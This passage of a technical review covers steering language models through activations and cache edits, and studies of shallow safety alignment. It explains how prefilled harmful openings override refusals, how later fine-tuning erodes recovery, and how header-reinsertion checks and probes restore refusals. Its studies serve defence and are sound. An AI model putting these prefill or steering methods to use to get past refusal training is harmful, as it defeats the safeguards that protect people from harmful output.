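Vitenko's method, VERS, addresses whether a reasoning model begins its next paragraph with a doubt, a choice it makes many times in one reply. To build the vector, Vitenko trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to turn such a description back into a state. Vitenko then used descriptions of the states at 35 points in a single solution where the next paragraph began with a doubt. In each description, Vitenko replaced the part that predicted the next words with a prediction that the solution would continue, then converted both versions into states and averaged the differences. Generation requires only the resulting vector.

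A single edit made the model less likely to express doubt but usually didn't prevent it. At points where a paragraph beginning with "Wait" came next, the model started the new paragraph with a doubt in 96.5 per cent of continuations without an edit. One edit at a quarter of the usual strength reduced this to 74.2 per cent, and a random vector of the same length reduced it to 94.1 per cent. The test followed each continuation for only 60 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the edit affected later paragraphs.

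Vitenko also tried four delays before the steering at paragraph breaks began, on the same 200 questions, with one reply per question.

| Steering starts at token | Average reply length | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3,856 | – | – |
| 0 | 1,981 | 48.6% | −4.0 (−9.9 to +1.9) |
| 256 | 1,870 | 51.5% | +2.5 (−2.6 to +7.6) |
| 512 | 2,049 | 46.9% | −1.0 (−5.8 to +3.8) |
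| 1,024 | 2,152 | 44.2% | +1.5 (−2.3 to +5.3) |

When steering began made little difference to the saving. Delaying it by 1,024 tokens, more than a quarter of the average unsteered reply, reduced the saving by only 4.4 percentage points compared with steering from the first paragraph break. The model can express doubt at each break, so steering that starts late misses the early breaks but still affects the later ones. The accuracy intervals are too wide to rank the delays by accuracy.

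Steering could still shorten the model's checking when it began long after the first words of the reply, once the model seemed to have its answer. In another experiment, with 387 questions, Vitenko asked the model for its current answer at each paragraph break and waited until four in a row agreed. After that point, the model normally reasoned for another 2,388 tokens, compared with 588 under steering. Steering changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +2.7. Returning the agreed answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, so that answer often wasn't final.

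### Holding the words fixed

To measure what the edited cache states do on their own, Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in all. The model processed the same text of each answer twice, once with the vector added at the same paragraph breaks as during generation and once without it. Vitenko then divided each token's probability with the vector by its probability without it.

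The median ratio was 793 for tokens right after a steered break, so the direct effect was very large. For all other tokens, which the vector could affect only through the cache, the median was 1.00. About 99.1 per cent of these ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 in 1.9 million exceeded 10.

The remaining 0.9 per cent still amounts to about 22 tokens per answer. Most tokens hardly affect the outcome of a reply, so a change at a few important ones could matter without moving the median. The choice to doubt usually appears in the first token of a paragraph, and in these runs every paragraph break in the reasoning was steered directly. The replay therefore can't show whether earlier edits, through the cache, also made doubt less likely at the next break. A test of that would have to stop steering partway and replay the following breaks without it.

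### One edit to the cache

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* provides the clearest case of an edited state that guides a whole reply. Its authors took prompts whose worked examples included reasoning and subtracted the keys and values of matching prompts whose examples gave only answers. They then added the average difference to the stored keys and values of one prompt token:

*K* + *c*ₖ*S*ₖ and *V* + *c*ᵥ*S*ᵥ

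Here *S*ₖ and *S*ᵥ are the two average differences, and *c*ₖ and *c*ᵥ set their strengths. The edit applies at every layer. A neutral token, such as a line break, follows the edited one so that the model can read the edited entry when it computes its first word.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the intervention lengthened the average reply from 156 to 297 tokens, while asking the model to think step by step produced an average of only 175. Accuracy improved less consistently. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter model improved from 66.2 to 73.6 per cent on a sample of competition problems.

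The edit could also select a style of reasoning. The researchers steered a very small model with vectors from solutions written in five styles, testing 20 questions per style. The replies had the intended structure in 95 per cent of cases for both numbered steps and chains of cause and effect, and in 90 per cent for analogies, but in only 15 per cent for a format that labels premises in brackets.

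The edited cache must have changed the first word, because there was no steered text yet. After that, the words themselves could have sustained the effect. All the replies in the analogy style began with "Just like", and a model that has written those words is likely to continue with an analogy whatever is in its cache. The experiment shows that an edited cache can start a lasting effect, but not that the cache sustains it.

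Several differences could explain why the edited states mattered here and hardly mattered in Vitenko's replay. Cache steering changes the keys and values at every layer, while VERS adds its vector about 70 per cent of the way up the model and so can change them only in the layers above, about a quarter of the total. Cache steering also edits the end of the prompt with a vector that represents a general way of answering, while the VERS vector represents what comes next in one paragraph. Finally, Vitenko measured whether the edits changed the probability of words that a steered model had already chosen, while the cache-steering experiments let the model choose new ones.

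### Damage that builds up

If steering continues throughout a reply, its effects can add up, because each token reads the altered cache entries of earlier tokens before it receives its own push. A rough calculation shows how much the share of steered tokens matters. Suppose that steering adds *u* to a share *s* of the tokens, and that every token also takes over a fraction *g* of the average change in the tokens before it. The average change *m* then settles where *m* = *su* + *gm*, which gives

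*m* = *su*/(1−*g*)

When *g* is 0.5, steering every token produces an average change of 2*u*, and steering 4 per cent of them produces one of 0.08*u*. If *g* is 1 or more, the change keeps growing. Real attention is uneven and the layers aren't linear, so the formula only illustrates the mechanism.

Damage from steering at every token can become visible over a conversation. According to Vitenko, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), by Kang, Liu and colleagues, shows that such edits make the output incoherent after a few turns. Herbster and colleagues also saw heavy repetition under uniform steering. If the software keeps the cache between turns, the edited states remain available to every later reply. If it discards the cache and reprocesses the conversation from its text, the edits disappear, but any damaged or repetitive words stay.

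Vitenko found no such build-up within a reply when steering only at paragraph breaks. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. Sparse steering can still do harm if each added vector is too strong. In a model with 235 billion parameters, adding a vector twice as long as the state caused loops, and 39 per cent of replies reached the token limit. On competition problems, the smallest model switched to Chinese in 37 per cent of replies even at the normal strength.

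### Steering once or throughout

The experiments suggest that how long to steer should depend on when and how often the relevant decision arises. Steering only at the last prompt token is a sensible first choice when the opening of the reply determines the feature, or when the vector imitates an instruction that applies to the whole reply. Steering for a few more tokens may help if the first word is compatible with both outcomes, as "Due" was. If the decision recurs, steering is needed each time, and it still works if it starts late. The experiments give little support for steering every token by default, although doing so sometimes gives the most control. A rule that picks the tokens during generation might do better than any of these fixed schedules.

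Most of the lasting effects could have persisted through the generated text, since language, politeness and reasoning style all appear there and can influence later tokens. The formatting result is the hardest to explain this way, because ordinary mathematical reasoning need not indicate how the last line will be formatted. That makes it the best place to look for an effect carried by the edited states alone, without help from the text.

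### Separating the states from the words

An experiment could settle the question by independently varying whether the edited states are kept or reset and whether the steered run's words are kept or replaced.

1. Generate one reply with brief steering and one without it, from the same prompt.
2. Cut both at the same stage, well after the steering has stopped.
3. Process the steered reply's words twice from the beginning, once with the vector at its original position and once without it.
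4. Do the same with the unsteered reply's words.
5. Continue from all four caches many times, without further steering, and compare the outcome distributions.

Step 3 has to rebuild the whole cache, because resetting one entry doesn't remove its influence on later entries. In step 4, adding the vector at the last prompt token is straightforward because both runs share the prompt. For VERS, the experimenter would add it at the paragraph breaks of the replacement text.

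The table shows what four simple explanations predict, using invented rates of 80 per cent for the steered outcome and 10 per cent for the normal one.

| What carries the effect | Edited states, steered words | Reset states, steered words | Edited states, original words | Reset states, original words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| States only | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
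| Either is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Both are necessary | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All four conditions are necessary. Vitenko's replay compared edited and reset states only with the steered words in place. That comparison can't distinguish "words only" from "either is enough". In both cases the words sustain the effect, so resetting the state would change nothing, even if the state could sustain the effect alone. A matched-prefix test under continued steering, which starts steered and unsteered runs from identical text, can't separate the routes either, because the vector still acts directly on each new token.

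Testing whether the two routes depend on each other requires a contrast of all four rates. With 200 endings in each condition, that contrast has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The endings should come from many prompts. The model would rarely produce original words together with edited states by itself, and this mismatch alone might change the outcome, so the same procedure should also be run with random vectors of the same length.

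The formatting task would be an easy place to start. An experimenter could take the reasoning from an unsteered solution, stop just before the last line, and process it again with the vector added only at the last prompt token. The model would then write only the last line. If the answer changed from boxed to plain, the edited states must have carried the format through reasoning written without steering.

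## Refusals: the opening words and recovery later in a reply

Refusal is the best-studied decision that a model usually makes in its first few tokens. If a reply to a harmful request opens without a refusal, most models keep complying. Defenders therefore need to know whether a model can still recover later in the reply, and what helps it recover.

### What safety training changed

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, and developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their pretrained versions. For 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, they had both versions predict every token of the answer. They measured the gap between the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,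 the formula that Dynamic Activation Composition uses to set its steering strength. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the pretrained version did, despite its safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The opening also strongly affects models without safety training. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 per cent of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues began the pretrained models' replies with similar phrases and had GPT-4 judge which replies were harmful.

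| Prefilled opening | Harmful replies, pretrained Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies, pretrained Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These effects are large for so few words, and they fit the leverage formula because refusing and complying openings lead to very different outcomes. The shortest apology is the least effective, perhaps because an apology can also introduce an answer, just as "Due" can begin either an English or an Italian sentence.

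Training can exploit this shortcut because the probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor stays at one. Qi and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training rarely lowers the second factor. First, people who write example replies don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there is little left to correct.

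### Refusal by depth

Refusal by depth, *R*(*d*), is the probability that a model refuses after the first *d* tokens of an unwanted reply. To estimate it, an experimenter starts the model's reply with those tokens, lets the model continue, and measures how often it refuses over many requests. *R*(0) is the ordinary refusal rate.

The curve resembles the outcome curves from resampling, except that the model usually did not write the opening text. It therefore shows how a model responds to a bad opening, but not how often the model would write one. If a model starts a harmful answer in one reply out of 1,000 and never recovers, only 0.1 per cent of its replies are harmful. Poor recovery matters most when someone else can write the opening, or when a long conversation makes a bad opening likely.

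Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) measured how often several families of chat models refuse at different points in an unwanted reply, by looking for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100 per cent at the start to below 10 per cent after 25 tokens of such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as strongly trained to recover, refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 tokens.

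Qi and colleagues scored the harmfulness of the whole continuation instead. The share of harmful replies from the Llama 2 chat model rose from almost zero to 42.1 per cent after 5 unwanted tokens, and to 57.0 per cent after 40. Most of the increase came in the first five tokens, as one would expect if the opening words determine whether the model refuses.

The two scores aren't exact complements. A model that drifts into harmless text without refusing fails the first test and passes the second, while one that writes "I cannot" and then complies may do the opposite. Depth is also confounded with content, because a longer unwanted beginning contains more harmful text. Placing the same short unwanted passage after different amounts of neutral text would help separate their effects.

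### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to show the model recoveries. Each training example joined a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful reply *h*, and a refusal *r*. The result reads oddly, since the refusal can begin in the middle of a sentence, and people would be unlikely to write such text themselves. In half the cases *k* was zero, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimised the average of

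−0.2 log *P*(*r* | *x*, *h*₁ … *h*ₖ) − 0.8 log *P*(*y* | *z*)

where *z* is a harmless request and *y* is the original model's reply to it. The second term discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. With 256 harmful requests in the training set, the Llama 2 chat model improved greatly.

| Unwanted tokens already in the reply | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
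| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training reduced general quality only slightly. In comparisons with a fixed older model, the share of the trained model's replies that the judge preferred fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Recovery also helped when nobody had written the opening of the reply for the model. Varying the sampling settings can make a model miss its usual refusal phrase by chance, and the rate of harmful replies produced this way fell from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent.

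All four depths in the table lie within the range covered in training. Zhang and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model the same kind of training and tested it at 500 tokens, about five times deeper than that range. It refused 47 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the test set, while the unmodified model almost never did. The protection therefore extended beyond the first hundred tokens, but it weakened with depth.

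Later training can also remove this ability to recover. Zhang and colleagues trained the recovering Gemma model for 50 steps on ordinary, harmless instructions, and its refusal rate after 100 unwanted tokens dropped from 90 to 10 per cent. After adapting such a model, a developer should therefore measure again how often it refuses after different numbers of unwanted tokens.

Qi and colleagues offer a different safeguard for developers who mainly want to preserve the refusing opening. During later training, they penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens much more heavily than changes further on. When they trained the Llama 2 chat model this way to summarise conversations, 3.2 per cent of its replies to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 23.4 per cent after normal training. Its summaries were nearly as good as those of the normally trained model.

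### Why later tokens change less

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute shallow alignment to how training distributes corrections. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that govern them receive corrections from many parts of the text, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. Safety training therefore ends before the model's behaviour at later positions has fully changed.

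To find the unfinished places, they looked for base-favoured tokens, to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are weak evidence for the theory. Probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ at all, the pretrained model must give some tokens a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. The count was also highest at the opening, where safety training had changed the model most, so a high count alone isn't enough to identify a place that training failed to affect.

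An intervention during generation provides better evidence that the difference between the two models matters. At every step, Bach and colleagues subtracted

α(logit in the pretrained model − logit in the chat model)

from the score of each base-favoured token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of four-token unwanted openings from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 68.0 to 66.8 per cent. The method needs both models running throughout the reply, and four tokens is a shallow test.

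They then trained a similar correction into the weights, so that no second model was needed, and tested it with longer unwanted openings. The success rate fell from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1 to 16.4 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama 2 it was 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. That difference is too small to support one explanation of shallow alignment over the other.

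A lack of training examples that require a change later in the reply may explain much of the pattern, even if the training signal has no special weakness. Pretrained models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so ordinary refusal examples leave little to learn after the opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied examples that required a later change, a few hundred requests were enough to produce it.

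The training procedure can also affect depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly a staged training method and a standard one suppress the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression over three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The staged method also made the models more robust to unwanted openings.

### Reopening the decision in the middle of a reply

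Zhang and colleagues' own remedy leaves the weights alone. Chat software marks the start of each of the model's turns with a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header. Their method inserts the header again during the reply, in these steps:

1. After every 100 tokens or so, the software makes a temporary branch of the reply, reusing the key-value cache.
2. It adds the assistant header to the branch.
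3. The model writes up to 20 tokens there.
4. If they contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the reply.
5. Otherwise it discards the branch, and the original reply continues unchanged.

In a second version, a linear probe replaces steps 3 to 5. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. The software applies the probe to the state at the inserted header and stops the reply if the probe classifies it as harmful.

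The table compares refusal rates for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with 500 unwanted tokens already in place. For the probe, a stopped reply counts as a refusal.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained recovery | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header, then up to 20 tokens | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
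| Header, then probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

In Claude Sonnet 4, the version without a probe restored refusal to over 95 per cent at the same depth.

The unwanted text is the same with and without the header, so the model hasn't lost the ability to refuse. The header ends the current turn and begins a new one, which puts the model back at the position where safety training had its greatest effect. The result therefore fits shallow alignment well. It also shows that a short, late intervention can change an outcome that would be almost certain if the model continued without it. Inserting an equally abrupt but neutral interruption would show how much of the effect comes from the header itself.

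The refusal a model generates depends on how well developers trained it. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model, reinserting the header restored refusals less reliably, although the probe still detected nearly every unwanted reply.

### What the model represents at the header

To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues collected harmful and harmless replies, inserted the header after every 25 tokens up to 500, and recorded the model's state at the header in a middle layer. This gave 600,000 training examples. On held-out replies, probes at the header were more than 99.5 per cent accurate across model families, much more accurate than probes at the latest generated word. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the text grew, harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at the header but harder at the latest word.

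A likely reason is that the model makes different predictions at the two positions. In the middle of a sentence, its internal state is mostly used to choose the next word, which depends on grammar and local detail. At the header, the model has to determine what kind of reply to begin. Safety training has tied that choice to whether the conversation is harmful, and attention lets the model gather evidence from all the preceding text at the header.

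The header also has the simpler advantage that its tokens are always the same, so differences between its states must come from the context, whereas the latest word varies from reply to reply. This constancy can't fully explain the header's advantage, because Zhang and colleagues also tested an inserted line break, which is equally constant, and it gave a weaker signal than the header tokens.

They also tracked features associated with refusal in one harmful reply from a Gemma 2 model. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header. This agrees with the probe results, but it is a single example, and the tool that extracted the features came from the pretrained version of the model.

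The near-perfect scores at great depth should be read with some caution, because the probe could have learned to recognise a style of writing. The harmful replies used to train it came from the same source as those in the depth tests, while the harmless ones came from elsewhere. Style is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the probe also worked on harmful replies that Gemma 2 wrote itself in response to adversarial prompts. It reduced the prompts' success rate from more than 50 per cent to 2 per cent, and wrongly stopped only 0.4 per cent of replies on XSTest, a set of safe requests that contain alarming words.

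A probe can read information that the model never uses, as the rhyming experiments showed. Here, most of the models refused when the header was reinserted to begin a new turn, which is evidence that they do use the information the probe reads. A model can therefore still represent the harm in a reply after it has stopped acting on it. The DeepSeek model's states clearly distinguished harmful replies even when it failed to refuse.

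This representation lasted longer under further training than the trained recoveries did. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99 per cent of Gemma's unwanted replies at 100 tokens. The probe requires access to internal states, and some unwanted text can appear between checks, so planning a schedule involves considering how often to check and how much computation the checks take.

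### Putting the decision in writing

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a few early tokens decide the reply and use them to defend against conversations whose harmful purpose emerges over several turns. Before each reply, their model writes a line about the user's intention and then a label, "comply" or "refuse". Reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing the right label at the end of a conversation. A second version allows a safe alternative to refusing and uses a separate model as judge.

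On five sets of such conversations, the version with two labels raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent in Qwen3 8B. It also raised the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest, from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent in Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 per cent in Qwen.

The label has a lot of leverage. Ma and colleagues gave an untrained Llama model the same instructions and sampled its replies to harmful requests many times. The model normally wrote "refuse" but occasionally wrote "comply". About two thirds of the replies after "comply" were harmful, compared with almost none after "refuse". These rates estimate *V*(*w*) in the leverage formula for the two labels. The trained models almost never sampled "comply" on these requests.

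Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test by overwriting the label. When they forced "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they forced "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models were still much safer than the untrained ones. The training had evidently changed how the models wrote the reply as well as how they chose the label.

Ma and colleagues also used 104 held-out conversations to measure how much protection remained after the decision. They forced the label "refuse", added the first *k* tokens of an unwanted reply, and let the model continue. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model stayed safe after short passages and gradually lost its protection as they grew longer. The trained Qwen model gained little, and at larger values of *k* it was no safer than the untrained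 one.

The Qwen model had the better safety score in ordinary conversations, so this score doesn't predict how a model behaves after an unwanted reply has started. A defender has to measure how often each model refuses at different points in a reply. Ma and colleagues designed their method for attackers who control only the user's messages, and don't expect it to withstand an attacker who can write any amount of the model's reply.

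### Who can still write the opening

Whether users can write part of the reply depends on the provider. Anthropic's current models return an error if a request contains such text, called a prefill, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Its *Prompting best practices* says prefilling ended because models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary, and it doesn't mention safety.

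Other providers still let developers write the start of a reply. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation describes this as a test feature. Huawei Cloud's model-hosting service also supports it, according to documentation from August 2026.

Anthropic's restriction removes one way to get past the opening words of a reply, but it also makes independent testing harder. The newest closed model in Zhang and colleagues' study is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and outside researchers can't repeat the test on Anthropic's current models through the public interface. The study's low refusal rates therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for those models.

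Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies and switch off a header check, so protection has to come from the weights, for example through recovery training. A provider that hosts a model and allows prefilling can also run the header check on the supplied text before the model adds its first word.

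## When the model corrects itself while still being steered

An intervention can change how a reply begins without changing how it ends, even if the intervention never stops. Recovery training can teach a model to turn back from a harmful opening. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sometimes returned to the user's question without such training, while a steering vector was still acting on every token. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

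### Restarts under constant steering

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. At every generated token, they boosted one sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They left out abstract features because drift towards an abstract topic is harder to recognise. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average relevance score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Without steering, the models averaged about 88 to 92.

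Another language model divided each reply into attempts and scored each one. A new attempt began wherever the text explicitly started over, for example with "Wait, that's not right". A reply counted as improved if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for human body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. This second attempt also mentioned Snell's law, an unrelated law of optics, so the steering still had some influence.

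Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered replies and improved in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1 per cent. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering, so steering caused the restarts. The restarts don't depend on sparse autoencoders, because vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6 per cent in 278 replies.

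Restarts also depend on steering strength. In a separate sweep, they were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

### Off-topic text is enough to cause a restart

A model might restart because it reads its own off-topic text or because its internal states respond to the vector. To test the first explanation, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B's reply with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies and let it continue.

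| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 characters prefilled, no steering | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| 1,100 characters prefilled, no steering | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| 1,500 characters prefilled, no steering | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| 2,000 characters prefilled, no steering | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Same questions, steered throughout | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

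The unsteered model restarted when given only the off-topic text, so that text is enough to cause a restart. Continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The difference in frequency is partly due to selection, because the experiment needed long off-topic passages and excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

The control doesn't rule out a direct effect of the vector when it is present. Testing for one would require the reverse experiment, steering the model after an on-topic opening and counting restarts that occur before the text drifts.

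### Why the reply stays on topic afterwards

Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences could keep the rest of the reply relevant despite the steering. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B had corrected itself successfully. A judge scored only the relevance of the continuation.

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered reply with no prefilled opening | 8.7 |
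| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| What the steered model wrote after its own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening was as long as the passage after the correction. It raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own correction raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates.

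This comparison probably overstates the unexplained half. The correction had worked in all 447 replies, whereas the second condition includes every continuation, good or bad. In the main experiment, only about half of restarts led to an improvement. If the failed ones scored 8.7, like steered replies with no opening, the average over all restarts would be about 32, barely above the 30.4 for a matched opening. A fairer test would cut every reply, including the failures, just after the words that announce a restart, and sample new steered continuations from there.

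### Changing how often the model restarts

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in restarts by comparing replies paired with their own questions and replies paired with the wrong ones, and found 26 whose activity differed. They then set all 26 to zero during steered replies. In another experiment, they left the features alone and instructed the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

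| Condition, all with steering | Restarted | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features of similar activity set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the 26 features cut restarts by a quarter, and removing random features didn't, so the 26 contribute to restarts, though most restarts still happened without them. About half of the 26 were no more active on mismatched replies than on matched ones, so the set isn't a clean detector of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered the improvement rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but that is a difference of only three replies out of about 240 per condition.

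The instruction had a much larger effect on how often the model restarted, but in every row of the table, about half of the restarts led to an improvement. The instruction may simply have made phrases such as "wait" more likely. Training had a similar result when McKenzie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on text that drifts off topic and is then corrected, applying the training only to the correction. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

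### Can a model detect the vector itself?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the vector for a concept, and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported the injection before the concept had affected its text, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own words. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without a vector.

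Detection was much rarer when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the vector. The questions that led to restarts in Llama didn't mention steering either, which is another reason to think that most restarts are a response to the text.

Lindsey also tested whether models recognise that a prefilled word did not come from them. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say an out-of-place word, the models typically called it an accident. Adding the word's vector at positions before the prefilled word made Opus 4.1 more likely to claim the word as its own. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect.

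A model's reports can understate what its internal states contain. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters has many features that each respond to certain disturbances and together suppress other features that otherwise produce the answer "No". Removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false reports from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In the OLMo family, the ability to detect disturbances appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated replies.

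A vector can also remain detectable after steering has stopped. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a fixed-text conversation, then asked about an injection in the second turn. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent with a plain question and 39.9 per cent when the prompt also explained how a model might detect such a change. Without an injection, the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8 per cent. The same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B, the model that restarts, less accurate.

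A model that answers "yes" when asked about an injection hasn't always detected it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection also made "yes" more likely for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift explained the whole effect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested much larger models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. At some layers, though, reports about their own states were clearly more common than any of the control answers.

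Those models often got the content wrong. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three quarters of the time. A model may therefore detect something unusual without identifying the injected direction, which it would presumably have to do to cancel the injection.

### Detection does not bring resistance

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained seven models to report when they were being steered. The best detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false reports. They then steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than the same models without this training, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

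This doesn't show that detecting steering makes a model less able to resist it. At high steering strengths, the untrained models often wrote nonsense, which counts as resisting because it isn't the intended wrong answer. The training also did damage of its own. Without any steering, a Qwen model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 per cent before. Comparing these models with others trained equally heavily on an unrelated task would separate the effect of detection from the damage done by training. The results do show that a model can reliably report a steering vector and still follow it. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the computation of the answer.

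*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides the closest evidence of a model acting against steering. Berg and Kaiser told OLMo-2-32B that they had applied an "adjustment", without saying what it did, and gave the model a tool to remove it. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the steering vector represented negative emotional states, about 7 per cent for random vectors, and 4 to 5 per cent for positive ones. But the model could read what it had written under steering, so its gloomy text may have prompted the removal. The steered cache entries may also have influenced the model directly, because in the paper's other experiments they changed later choices even when all the text was identical.

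### Scoring the end of the reply

In the probability example, steering appears to have worked in the first sentences but to have largely failed by the last. An evaluation should therefore score the opening and the end of each reply separately and count the replies that change between them. It also has to let replies run long enough for a correction to appear.

Counting restart phrases misses some recoveries, because a model can drift back to the question without using one. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to find these silent recoveries, but it overrated them. Replies that it rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery received an average of 3.3 from a human reader. Since the published rates leave out silent recoveries, the smaller models may recover more often than those rates suggest.

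We can't attribute the difference between Llama-3.3-70B and the other models to size alone, because the models also differ in architecture and training and were steered at different depths. Steering was applied 41 per cent of the way through the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model and 59 per cent of the way through those of the 8-billion-parameter model, which left the larger model more layers in which to compensate. McKenzie and colleagues chose the earlier layer partly because it produced clearer restarts.

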